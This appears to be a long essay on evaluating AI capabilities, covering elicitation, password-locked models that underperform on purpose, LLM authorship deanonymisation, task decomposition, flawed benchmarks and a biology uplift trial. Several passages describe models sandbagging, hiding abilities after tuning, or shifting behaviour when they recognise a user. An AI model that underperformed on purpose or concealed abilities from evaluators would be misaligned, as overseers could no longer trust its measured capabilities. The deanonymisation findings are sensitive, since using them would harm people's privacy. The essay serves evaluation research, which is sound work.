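Each kind of test can also fail without any such intent. A prompt may be confusing, the model may never succeed during reinforcement learning, and training may need more examples than the evaluator has. In Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* (2025), Clymer is more worried about failures like these, which he calls "boring". He asks what would justify treating an evaluation result as an upper limit on what a model will do once people are using it. This standard is demanding because a score of 60% shows that a model can reach 60%, but a developer needs a further argument to show that it won't reach 80%.

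For a developer who only prompts the model, Clymer sets out an argument with three claims:

1. The developer has listed the ways in which the model might underperform. It might be averse to harmful tasks, for instance, or it might answer as a typical person would instead of as well as it can.
2. General training to be helpful has removed most of them, because they would also have shown up during that training.
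3. Any that remain are unlikely.

The second claim is plausible for habits that affect many tasks, such as refusing anything that sounds dangerous. It is much less plausible for a failure that appears only on the kind of task being tested. For example, nobody has reason to notice during ordinary training that a model doesn't combine facts about Nobel laureates and singers.

Fine-tuning on the task itself can deal with such narrow failures, if three other claims hold:

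1. Any underperformance that would affect the test also occurs on the training examples.
2. The training signal penalises it, so that a model does worse in training by underperforming.
3. Where the signal penalises underperformance, training actually removes it.

The first of these claims is weak when there are few training tasks. Clymer imagines a developer with ten dangerous tasks who puts five in the training set and five in the test set. If the model underperforms on only one of the ten, that task has an even chance of being in the test set, where training can't correct it. Drawing the tasks at random doesn't help much with so few. Even if the underperformance occurs in training, correcting it there may not correct it in the test. Greenblatt and colleagues' models also underperformed on kinds of problem that the researchers had never locked, yet training on those did little to unlock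 the others. For multi-hop questions, a thousand training examples that all use a country as the bridge may amount to a single task, and training on them may not correct failures on questions that use a year.

The second claim depends on the demonstrations. If people write them, training teaches the model to work as people do, which may not be how it works best. Clymer points to RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. An agent trained to check as rarely as the experts might do worse. The results with Llama 7B are a clearer example, since demonstrations below the model's own level limited its performance. Hubinger suggests training on weak demonstrations first, then using reinforcement learning to improve on them. When Greenblatt and colleagues combined the two, the locked models often reached high scores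 in fewer steps than with reinforcement learning alone.

Password experiments test the third claim directly, and it seems to hold for simple habits. Clymer expects models to learn "do not underperform" easily, as they do "do not refuse". He is less sure about abilities that don't come from this sort of training. For example, a model might be able to learn a new job over a month of work because it has learned to learn over days. Developers may have no practical way to train it on month-long tasks, in which case fine-tuning could not bring that ability out.

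A developer can try to avoid teaching the skill by making the training tasks different from the test tasks, but this weakens the first claim, because the model may then underperform only in the test. I don't think this trade-off can be avoided. How much it matters depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A developer who wants an upper limit on risk can accept some teaching, since it makes the model look more capable and the estimate more cautious. An evaluator who wants to know whether the original model could draw the inference can't accept teaching as easily, and has to look at how little training was enough.

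If the model still fails after training that could have taught it the skill, the evaluator doesn't have to decide whether a success would have come from a skill the model already had or one the training taught it.

### What would justify "cannot"

To show that a model cannot draw an inference, an evaluator first needs to show that it knows the premises, by asking about each fact in the same setting as the combined question. She then needs to show that it fails in more than one format, including one where it only has to recognise the conclusion, and to allow for guessing. The model should be able to reason in writing and have a reasonable scaffold and enough tokens, unless the claim is explicitly about doing without them. The evaluator then needs to fine-tune the model on several kinds of question that require the inference, using demonstrations at least as good as the model's own best attempts.

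These failures are stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability if the methods were likely to reveal it when present. Suppose an evaluator starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the model has the ability. If fine-tuning would bring out a hidden ability nine times in ten, a failure lowers that probability to about 9%. If fine-tuning would work only half the time, a failure lowers it to 33%. Trying ten prompts instead of one adds less evidence than it seems to, because prompts that share a confusing format tend to fail together.

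An evaluator can estimate her procedure's success rate with a password experiment, in which she hides the same kind of inference in a similar model and counts how often the procedure recovers it. The estimate will probably be too high, for the reasons Greenblatt and colleagues give. Clymer also points out that a developer can hide only an ability that someone has already observed. If no known method gets a model above 70%, this kind of experiment can't test whether the model's true limit is 90%.

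Explaining why a model failed helps show that it cannot draw an inference, because the explanation doesn't depend on whether the evaluator tried hard enough to get a right answer. For example, a model cannot complete a calculation in a single forward pass if the calculation has more dependent steps than the model has layers to carry them out, whatever the prompt. Most claims about what models can't infer have no such explanation.

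Balesni and colleagues' result with two invented facts comes closer than most to showing that a model cannot draw an inference, because the models knew the facts and had practised the task. But they could still combine the facts in writing, and Llama 3 8B sometimes managed without written steps when the second fact was a real one, so it would be false to say that these models can't do two-hop reasoning. The evidence supports the narrower claim that they could not combine two facts from separate fine-tuning documents in a single pass.

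## Which inferences do evaluators not think to test?

An evaluator who follows all of this advice can still test only the inferences she thinks of. A forum post from early 2024 gave two examples that few evaluations would have caught. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, used the base model of GPT-4 to simulate a conversation with an AI for help with a piece he was writing, and the simulated AI kept insisting that the piece was by Drexler. In the other story, a fairly well-known programmer gave a base model two draft paragraphs of a blog post. After about two rounds, the model produced a link to the place where she kept her drafts, and the link included her name.

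People who experiment with base models use the word "truesight" for a model's ability to work out who wrote a text, or something about the writer, when the text doesn't say. The post's examples of this are second-hand anecdotes. It includes no prompts or count of failed attempts, and a commenter who offered to ask for records didn't know whether any could be recovered.

### Why the usual tests might miss them

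The post gives two reasons. The first is that developers train assistants not to make things up, and naming a writer from two paragraphs looks a lot like making something up. A rater who doesn't know who wrote the paragraphs can't tell a good inference from an invention, so the training may discourage both. The post adds that GPT-4 often refused questions as too speculative, even when it seemed to know the answer. A base model hasn't had this training. It continues the text, and text on the internet often comes with its author's name.

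The second reason is that evaluators usually test a tuned model on a list of tasks, which includes only the tasks they thought of. In the post's phishing example, an evaluator will probably check whether a model can build a fake identity or a convincing website. She is less likely to check whether it can infer from someone's public writing that a pseudonymous account is also theirs, which an attacker could use to win their trust. A longer list helps only up to a point because, according to *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024), a more general system gains more than a fixed number of new uses. For example, users can combine tasks, and 100 tasks make 4,950 pairs.

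The author therefore wants researchers to spend more time watching models in open-ended use, much as Jane Goodall lived among chimpanzees and recorded whatever they did. The main aim is forecasting, because future models may have abilities unlike any on today's lists.

The second reason is close to being true by definition. The first is a claim about what training does to models, and needs measurements.

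### What models can tell about a writer

When the post appeared, one group had already tested a version of this ability. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) asked nine models to infer eight attributes of Reddit users, such as age, income and location, from 520 profiles containing 5,814 comments. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the writer lives in Melbourne, a city known for this manoeuvre. GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5% of the attributes, and one of its first three was right for 95.2%. Its accuracy ranged from 62.5% for income to 97.8% for sex, which even a random guess would often get right.

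GPT-4's answers counted as right if they matched the labels that the researchers had assigned by reading the profiles. The researchers could see which forum each comment came from and look things up for the harder cases, while the models had only the text. They also dropped any label they weren't fairly sure of. Inferences that evaluators don't think of can therefore be missing from the answer key as well as from the list of tasks. This key contained only what people had inferred, so GPT-4 couldn't get credit for inferring something they had missed.

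Naming the writer is harder. The review *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) reports that Llama 3 70B scored about 85% when choosing among ten possible authors of film reviews and blog posts, where guessing would score 10%. In *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026), the best of three open models scored 43.3%, and scores varied with the prompt and the choice of authors. In Drexler's story, though, nobody gave the model a list of candidates.

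Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested that open version of the question by giving each model a single text and asking who wrote it, with no list of candidates and no web search. Their largest set was 15,136 anonymous reviews by 3,342 reviewers for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' identities had ever been public, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer in 55.4% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 48.8%, Gemini 4 Argon in 37.7%, GPT-6.1 Sol in 22.3% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 5.4%. Guessing would score close to zero. Outsiders can't easily repeat the test, because only one of the researchers, a programme co-chair of the conference, had access to the reviews.

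Many ICML reviewers have published a good deal, which makes them a favourable group to test. On 1,258 recent Reddit comments, Fable 5.2 named the right account for 31%. The paper's abstract gives 69%, but that figure covers only the most active users. The same model's results vary enormously with how much a person has written or how widely people read them:

| Writers | Texts whose author Fable 5.2 named |
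|---|---|
| Reddit users with no posts in that forum in the past year | 2% |
| Reddit users with 1–50 posts there | 13% |
| Reddit users with more than 500 posts there | 69% |
| Fiction writers with no profile on Goodreads, a book-rating site | 4% |
| Fiction writers with 1,000–10,000 ratings | 50% |
| Fiction writers with more than 10,000 ratings | 100% |

Desai and colleagues also asked models to rate from 0 to 3 how familiar they were with each name. Opus 5.5 and Argon named the writer of at most 4.2% of texts by people they rated 0 and about 60% of texts by people they rated 3. This suggests that the models recognise people from what they learned in training, much as fine-tuned models inferred a hidden city from scattered distances. An evaluator who tested the models only on texts by her own friends might therefore reasonably conclude that they can't identify writers.

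### Style, subject or stereotype

A model could name a paper's author by knowing who works on the topic, without recognising anyone's writing. Desai and colleagues tested this by asking Opus 5.5 to name two researchers who work on the problem in each of 34 recent papers. It named one of the paper's authors for 12% of the papers when given five keywords, and for 53% when given the title and abstract. When given the full text and asked who wrote the paper, it succeeded for 76%. Knowledge of the field therefore explains much of the success with papers. The remaining gap isn't a clean measure of style, because the full text also contains more information about the research.

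Self-citations are an even easier clue. Fable 5.2 named the writer of 80% of public journal reviews that cited the reviewer's own work and 17% of the others, but only 106 of the 1,559 reviews contained such a citation. When Argon rewrote texts to disguise their style, Opus 5.5's accuracy at naming the writers of Reddit comments fell from 16.8% to 10.4%. For 34 stories by writers it knew very well, it named 32 of the writers before the rewriting and 27 or 28 after. Models seem to use both style and content, in proportions that depend on the kind of text.

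A model inferring a writer's attributes can take a different shortcut, which is to rely on stereotypes. Older people often write more formally, so a model that associates formal prose with age will do well on a random sample of writing. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write* (2026) uses texts by people of known age whose style goes against the stereotype, and six frontier models misjudged the ages. The paper also cites Wyss and Overdorf (2025), who found no measurable demographic bias when the true author was among the candidates, but when they removed the true author, the model tended to choose someone from the same demographic group. The 78.3% accuracy on age that Staab and colleagues reported may therefore rest partly on stereotypes that fail for unusual writers.

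### Does tuning hide the inference?

Desai and colleagues tested only tuned models at naming people, and the best one named the reviewer in more than 8,000 of the ICML cases. The two Claude models refused most often, but on under 2% of all documents. In Staab and colleagues' study, Meta's models refused no requests, Anthropic's refused 2.8% and Google's refused 10.7%, though many of Google's refusals may have been reactions to sensitive subjects such as domestic violence. These results are fairly strong evidence that tuning does not generally hide such inferences from someone who asks for them.

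Tuning may still make them less reliable. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of the 1,258 Reddit comments when the researchers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, but for only 14 when they queried the model directly. Fable 5.2 was also underconfident on the public texts, where its confidence averaged 17% and its accuracy was 27%. One would expect this from a model trained to avoid bold claims, although DeepSeek was confident but usually wrong.

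A proper test of the post's first reason would compare a base model with the tuned version of the same model on the same texts. There is little evidence on this. In the discussion of the 2024 post, a commenter gave GPT-4's base model a comment by someone who had written more than 11,000 comments on the same site, and the model assigned about 92% probability to the right name. A second person needed three prompts to get the name from ChatGPT, but a third got it from tuned GPT-4 in all ten tries.

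The commenter who tested the base model also made a second measurement, which supports the post's argument about forecasting. For a comment by a less prolific writer, the base model gave her name a probability of only about 6%, but this was about 1,100 times the probability it gave her name when someone else had written the comment. For a weaker model, the ratio was about 4. An evaluator who scored only first guesses would have given both models zero for this writer and missed a sign that the ability was growing.

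### What an anecdote can establish

In April 2026, more than two years after the post, the journalist Kelsey Piper made the ability widely known. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, Piper (2026) describes giving Claude Opus 4.7 a 125-word passage from an unpublished political column. The model named her as the most likely author, and it also identified her from a school progress report, a film review and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. She got the same result for the column when a friend ran the test on his computer and when she queried the model directly, so the model probably did not get her name from her account details.

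If Opus 4.7 named Piper for one in a thousand texts that she didn't write, four correct answers in a row would be almost impossible by luck, however many people ran similar tests. But the rate may be much higher for writers close to her. When Piper tried messages by a friend who publishes little, Claude named Piper and another member of the same chat group. If the rate were one in ten, four lucky answers would occur once in 10,000 series, and people tend to report the series that succeed. Controlled tests can measure this rate by including texts from other people, but Piper doesn't report it.

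Attempts to repeat her result show that such observations are unstable. In *Claude knows who you are*, Stevens (2026) reported that Opus 4.7 could identify him although he has very little presence online. He later added that his success rate had fallen from about 90% to 15% in a day, under what he thought were the same conditions. Several commenters got no correct guesses. One pointed out that a thousand people might try this every week and only the ten who succeeded would write about it. Another found that the chat service had given the model his approximate location. Desai and colleagues had a similar leak in an early run, when Claude Code quoted the account holder's email address while identifying him or her as the author of a text.

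In *Claude doesn't know who you are*, the same tester reported that the newly released Opus 4.8 refused far more often and never named him. Commenters disagreed about whether Anthropic had trained the model to conceal the ability or the model had lost it. For another writer, Opus 4.8 succeeded with one text and failed with a different one. A handful of chats can't settle the question, so an evaluator would need to test many texts and use some of the methods for detecting hidden knowledge.

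Open-ended observation can therefore show that an ability is worth testing and, with enough care to rule out leaks and luck, that it exists in at least one case. It can't show how common the ability is or which clues the model uses, and an ability that nobody notices may still exist. A controlled test can establish a rate and compare groups of writers, but only for the question someone decided to ask. Apollo Research's *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* (2024) argues for more rigour, partly because companies' safety policies already depend on evaluations and future laws might too. That is a good reason not to base decisions under those policies or laws on stories like Drexler's. The forum post, written partly in reply to Apollo, treats exploration as compatible with this rigour and as a large part of finding out what to measure.

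### Once someone has noticed

Ordinary tests work well once somebody has noticed an inference, so a reader of the post could object that evaluators don't need new methods. The post's author agrees about the tests, and expects that existing evaluations could measure and forecast even the pseudonymous-account example after someone had identified it. Desai and colleagues' study supports this, since it needed only a plain question, tuned models and texts with known authors. The reason to explore is then to find the right question sooner, which matters more when models improve quickly. Fable 5.2 named nearly twice as many Reddit users as Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released less than two months earlier.

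The reply works less well for inferences a model makes without being asked. Drexler wanted help with his writing and had not asked the model who he was. Asking a model "who wrote this?" tests whether it can answer, but not how often it works out who is writing during other tasks, or whether this changes what it does.

Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested the last of these in *User awareness in frontier models*. They put a user's identity in the model's context, such as an email address and job, then gave the model unrelated tasks. In one task, Claude Sonnet 5 chose what to do in a dilemma and then stated how confident it was that it would actually act that way. Its confidence was 5.0 percentage points lower when the user was Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, than when the user was an ordinary member of the public. She was one of the extreme cases among 280 identities,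 and the average shift for well-known people in AI was 1.4 points. But 22 of 24 models from six families shifted in the same direction for her, 16 of them by a statistically significant amount.

In the main experiments, a second model that read the models' reasoning found an explicit reference to recognising the user in only 0.84% of 14,066 trials. The study shows that a model can use what it knows about a person in a task that never mentions them. It doesn't show that models infer identities from style and then act differently, because the researchers supplied the identities. Many alignment tests, which check how a model tends to behave, use invented people and companies. Zhong and colleagues warn that such tests may miss behaviour that depends on recognising a real person.

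## How should evaluators check the steps they take for granted?

*Memphis* (Ahmed and Khalil, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-6.1 Sol managed two workers in Cairo over chat. The model had five shifts and 7,000 Egyptian pounds to get as many USB desk lamps built as it could, and it got two built. On the first day, a shop had five suitable stands, and the model had a worker buy one. Buying only one was reasonable while the model had no tested design, but it later bought parts for six more lamps and never got stands for them. An evaluator designing a lamp-building test would probably have concentrated on the electronics and not thought to test whether a model acts on the fact that more lamps need more stands.

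Evaluators may assume that a model will take an easy step or that it won't take a hard one. For example, they may conclude that it can't carry out a cyberattack because one stage needs an insight that takes experts hours. They also take a step of their own when they infer from a score what the model can do. More tests can check their assumptions about the model, but to check their own reasoning they have to look at how they graded the answers and what they want to use the score for.

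### Taking a task apart

Suppose an agent has to book a caterer for a meeting. One email gives the date, 3 June, and another mentions that the usual caterer is closed that week. The agent has to find both emails (step one), conclude that it needs a different caterer (step two) and book one within the budget (step three). It always finds the emails, but it draws the conclusion in only 20% of runs. It then completes the booking in 60% of those runs, so it succeeds in 12% of all runs (0.2 × 0.6).

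The 12% success rate alone doesn't show whether the model can infer that the usual caterer is unavailable. To check, an evaluator adds that fact to the prompt and reruns the task, and the model succeeds 60% of the time. Then she gives it only the two emails and asks whether the usual caterer can do the meeting, and it answers correctly 90% of the time. So the model can draw the inference but seldom does so unless asked.

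She can also use these figures to predict the result of adding the question to the full task and letting the model answer it. The model should get past step two in 90% of runs and finish 60% of those, or 54% of all runs. If it does, 42 of the 48 points gained by supplying the conclusion would come from raising the question and only 6 from answering it. If the result is far below 54%, the short question was probably easier than the real step, perhaps because the real inbox holds hundreds of other emails.

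Another model might have the same 12% and 60% but answer the separate question correctly only 25% of the time. Its main obstacle would be the inference itself.

Supplying the conclusion usually changes more than whether the model has it, contrary to what the reasoning above assumes. The model no longer uses tokens on step two, which matters if it tends to run out. A sentence about caterers in the prompt may also make it more careful with the whole booking. Separately, the runs that got past step two unaided may have been more careful than most, in which case their 60% would overstate how well the model usually does step three.

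To test some of this, the evaluator can give both versions the same budget from step three onwards, and add a true but useless sentence of the same length as the conclusion to the version without it. She can also supply the conclusion in runs that have already reached it, where it should make no difference. She needs a lot of runs, though. If only 10 of 50 runs without help get past step two, and 6 of those succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate among runs that get past step two is about 26% to 88%.

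### Benchmarks with intermediate steps

In a capture-the-flag task, an agent has to break into a computer system and find a secret string, the flag. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) took 40 such tasks from professional competitions and broke them down into questions about the steps. One task involves a login page that asks for one-time passwords. The evaluator asks which file contains the login details, which file contains the flaw, what the faulty operator in google2fa.php is, what type of value gets past the check, and what the flag is. GPT-4o failed the question about which file contains the flaw, but the next question names that file, and GPT-4o went on to capture the flag.

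Since the last question is the same as the original task, an evaluator can compare how often a model captures the flag with and without the earlier questions:

| Model | Flags captured without the questions | Flags captured with the questions | Average share of questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |
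| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |

With 40 tasks and one attempt at each, a single task is worth 2.5 points, so Claude's score fell by one task and GPT-4o's rose by two. The number of turns also changed. Models had 15 turns for the whole task without the questions, but 5 turns per question with them, or up to 25 on a task with five questions. Some of the extra flags may have come from the extra turns. o1-preview answered the most questions correctly but captured no more flags with the questions than without them.

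Google DeepMind combined milestones with expert hints in its 2024 tests of Gemini models for dangerous capabilities. When an agent got stuck, a human expert could help it, and the researchers measured how much information the expert had to supply. Picking the best of four suggested actions, for example, supplies two bits. Unlike a simple comparison of success with and without help, this measure distinguishes an agent that needs a small hint from one that needs most of the solution.

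The models in both studies are now far behind the frontier, and newer tests use longer tasks. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack, and on a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI built The Last Ones because even expert-level capture-the-flag tasks test specific skills in isolation. Counting completed steps shows where an agent stopped, but to find out why, an evaluator still needs to ask the separate question and supply the conclusion.

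In other recent benchmarks, agents also pass a much larger share of steps than of whole tasks. *The Agent's First Day* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2026) simulates an office where the agent has to find manuals, passwords and unstated instructions by searching files or asking coworkers. GLM-5, the best of the ten models, passed 72% of the checkpoints on average but completed only 45% of the tasks. In *HealthAdminBench* (2026), a set of healthcare administration tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 got 89.7% of subtasks right but only 51.9% of whole tasks.

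Such gaps can arise even if models have no special difficulty putting steps together. An agent with an 89.7% chance of passing each of six independent steps would complete all six about 52% of the time. To show that combining steps is itself difficult for a model, an evaluator would need to find an overall success rate below the one predicted from the separate steps.

### When the step seems too hard

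If no run gets past step seven of a ten-step attack, the evaluator has no evidence about steps eight to ten. The difficulty of step seven is little reassurance if the model completes the rest whenever she supplies that step's result, because a single improvement could then be enough for the whole attack. In *Cybench*, one improvement would clearly not have been enough for the hardest task, which took the first human team to solve it almost 25 hours. The questions pointed the models to the right kind of attack, but none of the models could carry it out.

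That was in 2024, and such assumptions go out of date quickly. No model could complete AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks before April 2025, but Claude Mythos Preview later succeeded at 73% of them. In May 2026, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the industrial attack, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. The newer version had the same name, so evaluators can't wait for a newly named model before they repeat the test.

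A model might also avoid the hard step. The evaluator lists the steps that she or an expert would take, but a model may find another route and succeed without doing step seven. She therefore also needs to run the whole task, even if the model fails one of the steps when she tests that step alone.

### What counts as a hint?

Among recent experiments, *DetourBench* (2026) comes closest to changing only one thing. It includes pairs of tasks with the same links, targets and correct answer. Both versions let the agent open a page called a point-in-time view, but only one has a sentence mentioning it. Across 160 pairs, removing that sentence reduced agents' use of the view by 63 percentage points and their success rate by 41 points. The agents could use the view, so most of the lost success probably came from not finding it or not seeing that it would help.

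Other hints help less. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) tested six agents in 116 situations from tasks where the order of actions matters. A reminder to consider dependencies changed success by between −2.8% and +5.2%. A worked example explaining that a mug has to be heated before it goes on the table raised one agent's success from 41.7% to 58.3%, but another's fell from 89.7% to 85.3%, a difference of five situations. An evaluator therefore learns little when one vague hint brings no improvement, and a worked example may teach the model something it didn't know.

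Ahmed and Khalil's hint had a much larger effect. They turned the first two shifts of the Cairo experiment into a simulation in which a language model plays the workers, the shops and the city. GPT-6.1 Sol delivered an average of 1.0 lamp per trial without help, and 9.2 when given the hint, a one-page note from an imaginary previous manager. The same note raised Claude Opus 5.5's average from 2.2 to 4.6. These results show that the task is possible, and that Sol can do most of it once it has a plan.

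The test doesn't show which inference Sol had failed to make, because the note covered where to buy parts, who could wire them, the scarcity of stands and what earlier managers had done wrong. Sol could have worked out some of this, but much of it was information about Cairo that Sol would have had to discover. To test an inference, the evaluator should supply only a conclusion that follows from what the model already has, such as "you need one stand for each lamp". Ahmed and Khalil also based the note on Sol's mistakes, which may be why it helped Opus less. The averages are rough, since they come from one trial of Sol in each of five versions of the city and three of Opus.

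### Reading the transcripts

An agent can also fail a step because of a fault in the test. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) gives an example from AssistantBench, a benchmark of web tasks. The benchmark's instructions were to return nothing if the agent couldn't find the answer, but the scaffold's instructions were to return an answer and mark it as false. Some models returned an explanation of why they had no answer, and the grader treated the explanation as their answer. An evaluator who saw only the score might conclude that these models can't tell when to abstain.

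Evaluators find such faults by reading transcripts, the records of what the agent saw, wrote and did. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends first deciding what to look for and checking that the record includes all the instructions the agent received. The evaluator then writes a rule for recognising the fault, refines it on some transcripts, and compares its results with human judgements on others. Finally, the evaluator counts how often the fault occurs in successful and failed runs, because a fault that is equally common in both is probably not the cause of failure.

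They tried this on the airline tasks of τ-Bench, where an agent has to help a simulated customer while following company policy. They began with tasks that nearly every agent failed, and tasks that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. Language models then judged from each transcript whether the agent should have passed, without being told whether it had. The researchers checked the results by hand and found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer contradicted the policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

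The main score was the share of tasks that an agent can be expected to get right five times out of five. Removing the faulty tasks, which were half of the total, raised the average score across 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%. The average on the faulty tasks works out to only about 1.6%, so removing them was bound to nearly double the score. The faults seem real, and another group had independently found many of them. But the search focused on tasks with suspiciously low scores. A search for undeserved passes might have lowered the corrected score.

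Even a complete transcript may not show faults in the software that runs or grades the test. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) reports four such errors in two public leaderboards, all found from published files without running any agents. The maintainers of one leaderboard reproduced the three errors affecting it and disclosed them within five weeks.

A transcript also can't establish what caused a failure. If an agent reads a long policy document and then makes a mistake, the length may have had nothing to do with it. *ProbeAgent* (2026) describes checking a suspected cause by building new tasks that share only that cause and seeing whether the same agent fails again. For instance, an agent that forgets to export a spreadsheet after an analysis might also forget to export a file after a database query. In both cases it finishes the work without delivering the result.

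Reading transcripts takes time and money, especially when each contains a million tokens. Kirgis and colleagues consider the objections that evaluators should spend the money on more runs instead, and that using language models to read the transcripts adds a source of error. They reply that finding one behaviour in a transcript is much easier than completing the task, and that reading a few runs closely reveals more than extra runs would. The τ-Bench result supports the second point, because more runs of a task with a wrong official answer would only have made the wrong score more precise.

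### From the score to the claim

Even if the task has no faults and the agent took every step, the evaluator still has to show that the score supports her claim. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives two conditions for this. An agent should succeed at the task if and only if it has the capability in question, and the grader should report a success if and only if the agent succeeded. A claim about what will happen outside the test also requires that the capability have the same effect there.

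OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows how the grading can fail. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software. A model gets a description of a problem and changes the code to fix it. It passes if the changed code passes tests that the model hasn't seen. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations.

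OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and at least 59.4% of the problems were faulty. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentions, so a correct program that used a different name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description hadn't asked for, such as fixes for three bugs when the description covered only one.

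Evaluators assumed that failing the tests meant failing to solve the problem. The benchmark's builders already knew this assumption was weak. In 2024, three experts reviewed each candidate problem to remove those with tests that reject correct solutions, but many got through.

OpenAI chose problems that its model found hard, so the 59.4% is not the error rate of the whole benchmark. The faulty problems number about 82, or 16% of the 500. If passing those required luck or inside knowledge, a perfect programmer without either would score about 84%, barely above the best model's 80.9%.

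Prior knowledge of the problems also affected the scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning for one of them referred to a detail from a later version of the software. OpenAI probed three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce parts of some problems or their official solutions. The scores were therefore too low in some cases and too high in others. The audit doesn't show what any of these models would score on a sound test, or whether they could have solved the faulty problems with fair tests.

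### From answers to results in a laboratory

Developers and governments worry that models could help a beginner do dangerous biological laboratory work. Models do well on written tests of laboratory knowledge, sometimes better than experts, but it is a further assumption that a beginner who can consult such a model will do better at the bench. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this assumption in a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026).

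The participants worked in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. All could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models of summer 2025, with the safety filters switched off. The main measure was whether a participant completed three tasks that together represent the process of producing a virus. Four of the 77 participants with models completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

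The trial exposed the assumption that a model which answers well in a written test will help a beginner get good results. This could fail if the beginner doesn't know what to ask, doesn't recognise a wrong answer, or understands the instructions but lacks the manual skill. Forty per cent of participants with models never uploaded a picture of their work. The models also made mistakes, particularly in a task that required them to analyse genetic sequences. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

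But the trial doesn't show that the models were useless. So few people completed all three tasks that the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate to a quarter or raising it 2.6-fold. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Given the actual success rate of the group without models, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

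Hong and colleagues therefore made their own list of steps, dividing four tasks into 22. For 21 of these steps, a larger share of people with models than without completed the step. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated an 81–96% probability, depending on the task, that access to language models helped people get further. This analysis suggests a modest benefit that the main measure could not detect. The researchers had also wrongly expected growing cells to be hard for beginners, since people normally learn it from a teacher. In the study, 55.3% of people without models managed it, as did 68.8% of those with them.

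The trial can't show what the models knew, or what someone with more training could have done with them. It also doesn't set an upper limit for current models, which are more than a year newer. A developer who cited the 5.2% as proof of safety would be assuming as much as one who cited a written test as proof of danger.

### Declaring the assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that regulators should require developers to publish and justify each assumption behind their evaluations, and that outside experts should review the list. Developers who argue from tests that an existing model is safe have to assume that they have thought of all the relevant ways the model could cause harm, that a model which fails the test tasks would also fail the dangerous ones, and that the evaluators got the model's best performance. Claims about future models need more assumptions,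 such as that warning signs will appear early enough to act on.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify the assumptions about existing models when the danger is that people will misuse them, because evaluators can find out what people would try. They see no way at present to justify all the assumptions for a model acting on its own, which might use a route that no human would notice. They propose stopping development of high-risk systems if the developer can't show that its assumptions very probably hold.

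If some of the assumptions can't be justified today, regulators who applied that rule strictly would have to stop a great deal of development, whatever the tests found. People who think the risks are high enough may welcome this, but the rule is a policy on how much uncertainty to accept, and the case for publishing assumptions doesn't depend on it. Publication has smaller drawbacks. Reviewing the assumptions takes time and expertise, and a list of overlooked dangers could give attackers ideas, so Barnett and Thiergart would exempt details that are unsafe to publish.

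A list of assumptions can also become a formality. SWE-bench Verified could have included a good-faith declaration that its tests accepted correct solutions, justified by three expert reviews of every problem, and the declaration would still have been wrong. A declaration is most useful if it gives outsiders something to check, as the published files did for the leaderboard errors. For the catering task, the evaluator might write: "We assume that the model can answer the question about the caterer as well in a full inbox as it did with two emails. We would drop this assumption if success on the full task, with the question added, were much lower than 54%."

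An evaluator can check her assumptions in this order:

1. Write down the claim that the score is meant to support, and what has to be true for the score to support it.
2. List the steps of the task, including those that seem too easy or too hard to be worth testing. Ask someone else to do the task and add any steps that are missing.
3. Run the whole task many times and record how far each run gets.
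4. Ask about each step separately, giving the model what it would have at that point.
5. Where runs tend to stop, add first the question and then the conclusion to the full task. Keep the remaining budget the same and include a version with a useless sentence.
6. Read transcripts of failures and successes, correct any faults in the setup and run the task again. Test suspected causes in new tasks.
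7. Give the grader correct answers in unusual forms and wrong answers that look right, and have people check its verdicts.
8. Publish the assumptions that remain, with the evidence for each and the result that would disprove it. Where there is no evidence, narrow the claim.
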